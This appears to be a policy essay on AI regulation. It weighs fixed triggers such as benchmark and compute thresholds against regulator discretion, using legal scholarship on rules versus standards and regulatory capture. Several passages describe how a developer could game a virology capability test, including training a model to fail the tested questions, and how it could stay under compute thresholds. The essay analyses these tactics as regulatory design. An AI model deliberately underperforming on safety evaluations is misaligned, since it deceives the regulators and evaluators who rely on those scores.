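# Fixed Triggers or Regulator Judgment in AI Regulation: Gaming against Capture

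## Fixed triggers and regulator judgment: the choice and how each side fails

A law on advanced artificial intelligence needs a way to decide which models it restrains. Lawmakers can write a fixed trigger into the law, which is a measurable condition, set in advance, that brings a legal consequence without anyone's judgment. For example, the trigger could be the amount of computing used to train a model or the model's score on a test. Or lawmakers can give a regulator discretion, the freedom to decide a case on its own assessment. (Economists who model regulation use "discretion" more narrowly, to mean how far the outcome depends on what the regulator reports.) Under either approach, developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose models, have a lot of money at stake and know more about their models than any official does.

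This choice is a narrower case of what lawyers call rules versus standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. The content of a rule is set before people act, while the content of a standard is set afterwards, when someone applies it. "At most 55 mph" is a rule and "drive reasonably" is a standard. A fixed trigger is a rule that leaves almost nothing to interpret. A standard leaves discretion to whoever applies it, and that is often the firm before the regulator. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that firms under a broad principle work out for themselves what it requires, and the regulator checks their interpretation later.

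Governments face this choice in December 2026. California's law on the most capable models took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), but none is law yet.

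### One model under two laws

A law could aim to hold back models that give serious help with biological weapons. This aim is realistic, since all three state laws list expert-level help in creating such a weapon among their catastrophic risks. Version A of the law would bar the release of any model whose score on a named test reaches a set level. Version B would let a regulator bar a model's release if it finds the risk unreasonable.

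Version A needs a test, and lawmakers have many to choose from. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight, from multiple-choice questions to long assignments that require programming. Suppose lawmakers pick the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of specialised questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the study that introduced the test scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. Suppose they then set the limit at 44%, about twice the experts' score.

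A developer now finishes a model, runs the test in private and gets 47%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but learns a test score only once the model exists. So the developer has already spent the money when it finds out that it may not sell the product.

The developer could get the score down to 44% in several ways. It could remove virology from the training data and build a model that really is less help to a weapon-maker, which is what the lawmakers hoped for. It could train the model to do badly on questions of this type and leave the rest of its biology alone. Or it could reconsider how it ran the test. Software and tools wrapped around a model can make it more capable, so the score may depend on whether the developer chose to test the model with them or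 without them. Any of these could lead to a score of 41% and a lawful release without any official having to agree that the model is safe. Developers normally want high scores because they advertise them, but under Version A they benefit from a low one.

Under version B, the regulator must weigh the 47% together with everything else the developer submits. Company reports show roughly what such a submission would contain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with the developer's new model, Beam, and others with a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection discloses that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and it treated the trial as one of several inputs to its own judgment of the risk. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness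 Report* (2026) relies on public and private tests that Meta selected, and Meta concedes that they do not cover every ability that could matter in real use.

Nothing in either report suggests bad faith, but the developer made many choices before any regulator could have reviewed the evidence. It compared Beam with a rival model, which measures what Beam adds to help that is already available. Comparing Beam with an ordinary internet search would have answered a different question and might have shown a larger difference. If a trial is too small to reach significance, its result is consistent with the model giving either no help or a good deal of it.

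The developer in the example could also cite good independent evidence that its 47% means little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading language models chosen for their strong scores on biology tests. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

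That result gives only limited support for release, because so few people finished that the data fit anything from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks found that the most likely effect was about a 1.4-fold gain, again with a wide range of uncertainty. The models also date from mid-2025, which is old for this field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Two competent officials could read all this evidence and disagree about release.

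### Gaming, and triggers that go out of date

Training the model to fail virology questions would be gaming, which means meeting a measured condition in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose. Gaming can be legal. It accounts for much of the effect known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes a worse guide to what it measures once people benefit from changing it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the effect in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the idea to AI oversight and argues that such measures will inevitably decay, so regulators should plan for it.

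To a regulator, a gamed result looks like a good one. Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* lists what a met target can conceal in a health service, and the list applies almost unchanged to version A. A developer could report the same 41% in four different cases. The model may know little virology. It may be weak on the tested questions but strong on others that were not on the test. The developer may have lowered the score without reducing the danger. Or the true score may be above the limit and the report may obscure it. A regulator that reruns the test can catch a false report, but a rerun is less useful against a model trained to fail the test.

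A trigger can also stop working even if nobody games it. Winter and Bullock's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes American limits on exporting supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon reached that speed. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, reaching 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the measure stayed in force until 2006.

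In October 2022, the US government began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia altered two of its leading chips to comply with the rule and sold those versions in China until a new rule covered them a year later. An older case is the 1967 treaty against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a system that sent missiles on an orbital path but brought them down before they completed a full circuit, which the treaty's wording allowed.

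One way to tell gaming from obsolescence is to ask whether the change would have happened without the rule. Computers would have become faster anyway, but Nvidia's altered chips existed only because of the limit. The computer clusters fall in between, because people built them for ordinary reasons and they happened to open a way round the rule. Gaming and obsolescence need different remedies. Regular revision deals with obsolescence tolerably well if officials keep to the schedule, but it works less well against gaming because each revision gives firms a new line to design around. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, saw this and threatened to control any chip redesigned around a cut-off "the very next day". Her threat amounts to backing a fixed trigger with an official's judgment of when someone has gamed it.

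In the running example, version A becomes obsolete when every new model scores above 44%, including harmless ones, or when the dangerous help shifts to tasks the questions don't cover. The second is already plausible, because AI agents have beaten the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation, and neither task consists of answering troubleshooting questions. A trigger may also fit badly from the start. If the trial by Hong and colleagues is a fair guide to the models of 2025, a limit on test scores could have barred some models that gave novices little practical help. Lawyers call such a rule over-inclusive, and they call a rule under-inclusive if it misses cases it was meant to catch.

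### Three ways judgment goes wrong

Critics of regulator discretion often treat three failures as one, though each has a different cause: bias toward the firm, inconsistency between similar cases, and honest error from poor information.

Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the regulated firm's interest and away from the public's. Bribery is the crude form, but probably not the usual one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of capture, stresses that firms often shape rules subtly and that the process need not be corrupt. In version B, the official who reads the file may hope to work for the developer one day, or may have spent so long with its staff that they now share the same view of the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is likelier where technology moves fast, where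 a few firms hold most of the resources and where industry knows much more than its regulator. AI has all of these features, which is a reason to expect capture but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Regulators can be inconsistent without being biased. Two developers might submit nearly identical files a few months apart, and different officials might approve one model and reject the other. Such mistakes might cancel out over a hundred cases, but that would not help a developer that was wrongly refused, or protect the public if a wrongly approved model helped somebody make a weapon. Unequal treatment is a fault when the cases are alike, but some differences between developers can justify it. Schuett and colleagues note that broad principles let a regulator treat firms differently according to their record of compliance, and there may be good reason to look harder at a developer that has misreported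 before.

A loyal and consistent regulator can still be wrong, usually because of information asymmetry, where the developer knows things relevant to the decision that the regulator does not. The developer knows what it trained the model on, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the file, while the regulator knows only what it has received and what it can find out for itself. It may approve a dangerous model because the small trial looked reassuring, or bar a harmless one because 47% looked alarming.

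These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside, since each can end with a dangerous model on the market. Honest error is especially easy to mistake for capture. If the developer selects most of the evidence, the regulator's mistakes will tend to favor the developer, and even ten lenient decisions in a row may come from officials who aren't trying to please anyone. In principle, giving the same regulator better evidence would separate the two, because an honest regulator would change its decisions while a captured one would find reasons not to. A government laboratory that can run its own tests is therefore a good remedy for error but a doubtful one for capture. Published criteria and written reasons should help most with inconsistency.

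### Between the two versions, and who writes the trigger

Few real laws rely only on fixed triggers or only on regulator judgment. Schuett and colleagues place rules and principles on a spectrum, and add that the right point on it can differ between requirements in the same law. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a compute threshold as its default test for models that pose systemic risk, but also lets the regulator weigh other criteria.

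Even version A requires more judgment than it seems to. Someone has to decide whether the test covers the bare model or the model with its tools, how many attempts count, and who runs the test. If the law leaves all of this to the developer, the trigger may have little effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI to show that a law may fail when regulated firms alone decide whether it covers them.

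Legislators also have to choose the number in a fixed trigger. A threshold of twice the virologists' average would be 44.2%, and the leading model in the original study scored less than half a point below that. A 40% threshold would have barred it. Neither figure follows from anything known about how much virology a weapon-maker needs. To choose, legislators will ask people who understand the tests, and many of those people work for developers. *Law Proofing the Future* describes large technology firms promoting standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals will struggle to comply.

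The recent state laws show how much a bill can change during drafting. New York's bill originally required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was gone from the signed text. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, while Illinois kept one. Legislators may have judged that too few competent evaluators exist, so these changes don't prove capture. But a developer that gets the wording it wants in a trigger doesn't need to influence the officials who later apply it, and its advantage lasts until the legislature amends the law.

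## What legal scholars say about choosing rules or standards

Much of the economic analysis of this choice starts from Kaplow's 1992 article on who has to work out what the law requires, and how many times. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the point with hazardous waste. To list the substances that factories may not release into the water supply, officials first have to find out which ones are dangerous and in what amounts. A standard that simply forbids hazardous releases only postpones that work. Each factory has to guess how the law will treat its waste, and the judge or official who decides each case has to settle the question again.

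### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Let R be the cost of writing a rule and S the cost of writing a standard. Let r and s be the costs of applying each of them once, counting both the firm's effort to interpret the law and the regulator's effort to decide the case. After n applications the rule has cost R + nr in total and the standard S + ns. The totals are equal when

n = (R − S) / (s − r)

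and beyond that number the rule is cheaper.

In the virology example, suppose, with invented figures, that version A, with its fixed limit on a test score, costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million to apply to each model. Version B, which lets a regulator bar unreasonable risks, costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply to each model. Version A costs $9 million more to write but saves $0.9 million per model, so the two break even at 10 models, when each has cost $11 million. After 30 models, version A has cost $13 million and version B $31 million.

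If developers release only four models a year that the law might cover, that makes 20 applications over five years. Version A then costs $12 million and version B $21 million, so the rule is still cheaper. But if the test keeps going out of date and officials have to rewrite version A every year, its cost rises to $52 million. Because the cost of writing each rule would be spread over only one year's models, developers would have to release about 11 a year for version A to cost no more than version B.

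How much this matters depends on what a revision costs. If officials can update the test for less than $2.25 million a time, version A remains the cheaper law over the five years. Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, but he argues that firms still benefit from its guidance in the meantime and that governments often revise detailed regimes such as tax codes. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats rapid change as a reason to prefer standards. For example, a safety device may cost too much to be worth fitting one year but be worth fitting the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it would then be out of date, while a standard that requires every precaution worth its cost would still give the right result.

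The supercomputer limit suggests that both are partly right, since American officials raised the number easily enough but were slow to give up the outdated measure.

It is easy to undercount how often a law is used because, as Kaplow warns, a law can guide a great deal of conduct while producing few disputes. For example, a developer consults a compute threshold when it plans a training run, even if it then decides to keep the run below the threshold. The number of models that reach a regulator therefore understates how often firms use the rule.

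Kaplow also argues that firms should follow the law more closely under rules, because learning what a rule requires is cheaper and so more firms will do it. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Posner restates Kaplow's model to show that a rule mainly saves legal expense if firms would pay for legal advice under either kind of law. A rule improves behavior when firms would look it up but would not pay to predict how a court will apply a standard. The largest AI developers would surely pay for advice either way, since a lawyer's opinion costs little compared with a training run. This argument for rules is therefore weaker for them than for dry cleaners, one of Kaplow's examples.

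Posner also doubts that lawmakers can use the model. They would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of harm both when firms know the law and when they don't. A legislature that had held enough hearings to learn all this would probably know enough to write the rule. If it prefers to guess, it must first decide whether a study is worth the money, which raises the same problem. In practice, Posner observes, legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws. His objection is strong against using the formula to get an exact answer. It is weaker against the claim that frequent use favors rules and rapid change favors standards, because a lawmaker can often tell which way those factors point without measuring them.

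Kaplow, citing the legal scholar Colin Diver, notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of firms. Suppose the regulator pays for the drafting, $0.3 million of the $1 million cost of each application of version B, and half of the $0.1 million cost for version A. Even a well-informed regulator that looked only at its own budget would find that a rule pays for itself after 36 models, rather than the 10 it takes when everyone's costs are counted.

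### Detail and timing are separate choices

Diver's article, *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), compares three ways to keep unsafe pilots out of commercial aircraft. The law could bar anyone over 60, bar anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or set out long tables of age, eyesight, blood pressure, flying hours and other factors and bar anyone with a dangerous combination. Diver judges each version by whether its words have a clear meaning, whether people can apply it easily, and whether it leads to the conduct the lawmaker wants. The age limit does well on the first two counts but worse on the third, because it grounds a healthy pilot of 61 and lets an unfit one of 45 fly. The tables may sort pilots better but are harder to use.

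Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is set from the question of how precise the law is, and this example mixes the two. The age limit and the tables are both rules, because their content is set before anybody flies. They differ in precision, which is how finely a law distinguishes between cases. Standards vary in precision too. An official who applies "unreasonable risk" might order a full medical examination or check only the pilot's date of birth. Kaplow points out that tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if it were simply asked what a person ought to pay.

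If a rule and a standard are equally detailed, they differ much less in how over-inclusive or under-inclusive they are. Suppose the regulator under version B would in practice look at three test scores and at whether the developer restricts access to the model. A rule could specify the same scores and restriction, and it would stop the same models. People who say that rules are always over-inclusive and under-inclusive are often comparing a simple rule with a carefully applied standard.

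Korobkin argues that even complex rules will sometimes misfire because lawmakers write them in advance and can't allow for every fact that turns up later. If version A had been drafted before AI agents were any good at laboratory automation, it would probably have left that capability out, however many other tests it included. The familiar complaint that rules misfire is therefore strongest in fields where developments are hard to predict, such as AI.

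Making a rule more detailed may increase or reduce gaming. Kaplow notes that in tax law, specifying more in advance may help people evade the law because they can see exactly what to avoid. But a more detailed rule can also close off a scheme that a simple one invited, and if it discourages enough schemes, everyone may spend less on lawyers. For a test of virology knowledge, the effect depends on whether the extra questions make the test harder to fail on purpose or only longer.

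The distinction between setting a law's content before and after the conduct is less clear for AI models than for speeding drivers. Kaplow says this distinction "may be moot" when an adjudicator decides about future conduct, as with a licence, because a definite answer comes before the conduct in either case. Version B works partly like a licence, because the regulator decides before the public gets the model. But by then the developer has already paid for the training. Version B is an ordinary standard for every choice the developer made during training, because the regulator sets its content too late to guide those choices.

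### How people read vague laws and exact ones

Korobkin asks what happens if firms and officials make the mistakes that psychologists have documented. One of these is self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favor. In experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favored whichever side they were assigned. A developer could likewise sincerely believe that its model poses a reasonable risk. Economists had expected vague laws to make people too cautious, because people would stay well clear of a line they can't see. Self-serving bias would make them less cautious, and Korobkin does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

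Adjudicators suffer from hindsight bias. People who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and even experienced decision-makers find this hard to avoid. An official judging after an accident whether a release was reasonable will be inclined to say no, even if it was. Korobkin expects this bias to be a problem only under standards, because someone applying a rule need only check whether the triggering facts were present. A regulator that decides before release, as in version B, mostly avoids the bias, but a court judging the developer's care after a disaster would be subject to it.

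Exact laws also distort behavior. Korobkin imagines a law that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night. A selfish resident plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside a sleeping neighbor's window, though he could easily wear headphones. The developer does the same when it trains a model to score just under the limit. More worryingly, considerate people may also start playing music at 99 decibels, because they take the legal limit as a sign of what good neighbors accept. A threshold could affect careful developers in the same way. A firm that would otherwise have held back a model scoring 43% might release it because the limit is 44%.

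Korobkin concludes that the considerations can favor either rules or standards and that lawmakers can only weigh them case by case, so the choice between the two must itself follow a standard.

### When only the firms know what compliance costs

Kaplow assumes in his model that compliance costs are public knowledge. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) drop that assumption in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. In their model, a regulator must set the same level of care, high or low, for every firm. In the main numerical example, high care by one firm is worth 0.5 to society. It costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, so society gains when the first kind take high care and loses when the second kind do. Each firm knows its own cost, but the regulator does not know how many firms of each kind there are.

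Under a rule, the regulator sets the level based on its best guess, and the firms comply. Under a standard, the firms act first, and the regulator sets the level after observing them. A firm that guessed wrong can then change course at an extra cost of 0.05.

If there are many small firms, the standard can do better. A firm with low costs infers that other firms probably have low costs too and that the regulator will end up demanding high care, so it takes high care at once. Firms with high costs reason the opposite way and don't take high care at first. The regulator can therefore infer the mix of costs from what the firms do. When every possible mix is equally likely initially, the best rule requires no extra care and gains zero, while the standard gains 0.076 on average, even after subtracting the cost of wrong guesses. The gain shrinks to 0.046 if extreme mixes are less likely, because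 the regulator then has less to learn. It disappears if changing course costs more than high care costs a low-cost firm, because both kinds of firms then act the same way and the regulator learns nothing.

A single large firm can act more strategically, because it knows that its own conduct will decide the level the regulator sets. Suppose changing course costs 0.45. A low-cost firm can take low care and wait. Making it improve at that point would bring a benefit of 0.5 but cost 0.55 (0.1 for the extra care and 0.45 for the change), so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will leave the firm alone. If the regulator had committed to a rule beforehand, the firm would have complied from the start and society would have gained 0.4. Kotowski and colleagues say that strict standards may face a "credibility crisis" under these conditions.

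Advanced AI resembles the single-firm case more than the many-firm case, since only a few developers train the most capable models. A developer puts the regulator in this position when it trains a model on virology papers and then explains that removing the knowledge would require retraining. However, the regulator in the theoretical model cannot impose fines, and a real regulator that can impose them could use them to make waiting unprofitable.

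Kotowski and colleagues describe rules as immune to such manoeuvres, meaning that a firm cannot influence a rule once it is set. Their model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out rule avoidance, so it gives no reason to think that rules are immune to gaming. A developer can game a rule without changing it, for example by training its model to fail the virology test.

### If someone can influence the adjudicator

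Most of this theory assumes that the person applying the law is honest. Economists who allow for mistakes usually treat them as random. Kotowski and colleagues mention capture, but they handle it by letting the figure for society's benefit stand for whatever the regulator values. The equations still hold, but the result is then the choice that best serves the regulator's aims, which may not be the public's.

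Influence biases a regulator's errors in a direction that firms can predict. Korobkin observes that an adjudicator with a personal agenda may draw the line in the wrong place, and that people who know this will adjust their behavior. A developer that expects a lenient regulator has less reason to make its model safe.

Influence and gaming also change the break-even calculation. Suppose influence leads the regulator under version B to wrongly approve one model in twenty, and each wrong approval costs the public $20 million. That adds an average of $1 million to the cost of each application, so version A breaks even after 5 models instead of 10. But gaming adds to the cost of version A. If gaming costs the public an average of $1 million per model, the break-even number returns to 10. If it costs $2 million, version A never breaks even, however many models the law covers.

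The possible harms from a dangerous model are so much larger than any drafting budget that the costs of writing a rule or a standard hardly matter. The choice between them depends on whether companies do more harm per model by gaming a rule or by influencing a regulator, and Kaplow's framework includes no estimate of either harm.

Korobkin gives one reason to think that influence is easier to contain under a rule, which is that people can more easily spot a misapplied rule and correct it on appeal. If the limit is 44% and the regulator approves a model that scored 47%, anyone who sees the score can see the error. A standard such as "unreasonable risk" gives them no number to compare the score with. However, a developer will appeal a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful approval, so this check protects the public only if outsiders can see the score and challenge the decision.

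A bad decision under a standard can also bind later cases. Kaplow and Korobkin both describe how precedent turns a standard at least partly into a rule. If a regulator approves the first model of a new type and treats the approval as settling later cases, a developer that swayed that decision has in effect written a rule for its competitors too. Kaplow adds that adjudicators often set precedents with little more information than lawmakers had at the beginning. Formal capture theory goes further than this work by modeling the firm's attempt to influence the regulator.

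### Principles first, under close oversight

Schuett and colleagues apply the distinction to the most capable general-purpose models and recommend starting mostly with standards. They say lawmakers should first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making systems safe and secure, though they could write some requirements as rules straight away. Regulators and third parties should closely watch how developers follow these principles, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Schuett and colleagues think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. They ask how specific each requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it, and they work through nine safety practices, including model evaluations and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

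Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind this advice, and most of them fit Kaplow's terms well. If the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new, rules will be expensive to write and will not last. If developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, a standard costs them less to comply with. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and a detailed rule might keep those practices from changing. One of their examples of a specific rule would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers would have to keep using that technique even after someone found a safer one.

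The other three assumptions are harder to reconcile. Developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, so someone has to check how they interpret the principles. But regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which makes them poor at this. Schuett and colleagues resolve the conflict by assuming that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules.

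The argument depends mostly on that assumption. It is somewhat plausible, since a person can often tell that work is bad without being able to write instructions for doing it well. But the regulator in version B assesses the developer's practices from evidence that the developer selected, while even an inexpert official can check whether a number exceeds 44%. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if someone successfully contests their assumptions.

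None of the seven is about the regulator's independence. An official may be able to recognize that a company's practices are inadequate and still have reasons to approve them. Close oversight could make this worse because it puts a small group of officials in long, regular contact with a small group of companies. Third parties help if they can examine the models directly and do not rely on the developers for income or continued access.

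## How a developer can satisfy a fixed trigger without being safer

The cheapest way for a developer to meet a fixed trigger may do little for safety. Suppose a law lets a developer release a model only if the model gets a safety score of T. The developer can raise the score through real safety work, a, or through gaming, g, which raises the score without making the model safer. Each unit of either adds one point, so the developer needs a + g = T. Real work costs 4a²/2 and gaming costs g²/2. Each extra point costs more than the last under both methods, because the developer makes the easy improvements first, but real work costs four times as much as the same amount of gaming.

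Total cost is lowest when the next point costs the same by either method. That point costs 4a through real work and g through gaming, so the developer sets g = 4a. Since the two add up to T, a = T/5 and g = 4T/5. If the law requires 10 points, the developer gets 2 from real safety work and 8 from gaming. If legislators raise the requirement to 15, real safety rises from 2 points to 3 and gaming rises from 8 to 12.

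In the virology example, the developer needs to bring its model's result down from 47% to, say, 41%. By this arithmetic, it would cut 1.2 points by removing dangerous knowledge and 4.8 by training the model to fail the questions. The trigger does some good, since the developer might otherwise have removed nothing. But a 10-point score would cost an honest rival 200 if it did only real work, while the developer that games the test would spend 40 for the same score, so competition pushes firms toward gaming.

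### Making gaming more expensive

Tightening the requirement doesn't change the proportions of real work and gaming. Legislators can change them by making gaming harder, for instance by keeping the test questions secret. If gaming costs m times as much as before, real work makes up m/(4 + m) of the score, which is half when m is 4, three quarters when m is 12, and nine tenths only when m reaches 36. A test that awards fewer points for gaming has a similar effect. If each unit of gaming earns half a point instead of a whole one, real work rises from T/5 to T/2, the same gain as from quadrupling the cost of gaming.

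The result can be worse if safety work and work on the score need the same staff. Suppose the developer would do some safety work without any law, because customers value it, and values each unit of real safety at 4. With no requirement it chooses a = 1. Now add a cost of 1.5ag, because engineers who spend time on the score are harder to spare for safety. The table compares real safety with and without that added cost.

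| Required score | Real safety, separate staff | Real safety, shared staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

When the same engineers work on both safety and the score, a mild requirement works well because they are already doing real safety work and the developer loses a lot by moving them. Under a strict requirement, the developer moves them to raising the score, and the model ends up half as safe as it would have been with no law. These figures are invented, so they can't show how strict a requirement would have to be before it reduced safety at a real developer. But the example shows that a regulator who sees scores rise after tightening a trigger can't infer that safety rose too.

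### What a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is a fixed trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It looks harder to game than a score. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes training compute as easy to measure and verify, difficult to manipulate, and more closely tied to performance than a model's size or the size of its training data. But it also notes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that a definition built on nested proxies can easily drift from its purpose.

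The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The usual threshold in the United States is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used that figure for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's current law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶, and the National Law Review notes that the law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

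Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends partly on which operations count. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital to the EU Act similarly includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and refines it with another 2 × 10²⁵ has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶.

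The Californian threshold also applies to both developers and models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, so one such model brings a company under the law. But the duty to publish a transparency report arises when the company releases a frontier model, so it still matters whether each model exceeds the threshold.

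### Ways to stay below the line

A developer could split up training to stay under a compute threshold. Training one model in stages no longer avoids the threshold in California, because the law counts later training, but a group of models is harder for the law to cover. Suppose a developer trains four specialised models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and writes software that sends every question to the most suitable one. Customers get a service that took 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations to build, but no single model crosses 10²⁶. Companies do use such software to choose between models, mostly to save money, but no one has documented a developer splitting a system to escape a threshold.

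A developer could also stay under a threshold through distillation, the common technique of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the new one takes 4 × 10²⁵, including the operations used to generate its training text. The new model is well below California's threshold unless the stronger model's training is counted too. The EU recital mentions synthetic data but not the training of the model that generated it. Distillation is a well-documented way to build cheap, capable models, but its use to avoid a legal threshold is only a possibility.

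Developers can also use more computation when running a model. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or makes fifty attempts and keeps the best, can do things that it can't do in one quick answer. A threshold on training computation doesn't count this. Companies already sell models that work this way because the results are better, so the practice would exist without any threshold. It would become gaming if a developer cut its training to stay under the threshold and compensated with more computation when customers used the model.

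The remaining method is accounting, because a developer has to decide whether to count abandoned runs, the computing it used to filter data, and experiments that shaped the final model. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have let the developer make a "reasonable" assessment of its own training cost.

Outsiders have trouble checking a developer's count of operations. In backslashN's forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic disclosed lower figures in December 2026, he tried to explain a number about four times smaller than his estimate. Part of the difficulty is that older chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a person who knows which chips a company used, but not the format, can be wrong by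 a factor of two. A regulator with a right to inspect the company's records, which Nesov could not see, would do better. The episode gives no evidence that any developer has misreported.

California's legislators seem to have expected this problem. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, directs the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers find out early whether the law covers them. These aims conflict somewhat, because outsiders can verify the number only from records that exist after training.

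A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. An analysis for the California Assembly describes duties to publish a safety framework and reports, without a particular standard for what they must contain. Meeting these duties costs very little compared with a large training run, so few developers would distort the run to avoid them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The weak incentive to game the threshold is another point in favor of mandated transparency.

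Developers may soon have a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, announced recommendations for independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. But if legislators tied the other measures to the present threshold, a developer could avoid far more than it can today by training a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold.

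### When training gets cheaper

A compute threshold catches fewer capable models over time, even if no developer tries to avoid it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The last figure is below both the EU's threshold and California's.

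This calculation assumes equal efficiency gains in small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and more in larger ones. In an invented example, one method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If the second year's gain were only fourfold because the run had become smaller, the capability would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2.8 × 10²⁴. The erosion would be slower, but the model would still be far below 10²⁶ operations.

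Anthropic gave evidence on 4 December 2026 that this has already happened. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss some highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

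Anthropic's figure doesn't establish that any particular Claude model falls outside California's law. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training done after pre-training, which the statute also counts. But if a company builds a model by continuing to train an earlier one, the earlier operations may count too. Readers of the announcement had to guess which models exceeded the threshold, and Nesov thought the largest ones probably did. If so, Anthropic could be a frontier developer even though most of its releases were not frontier models. A model "under 10²⁶" could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

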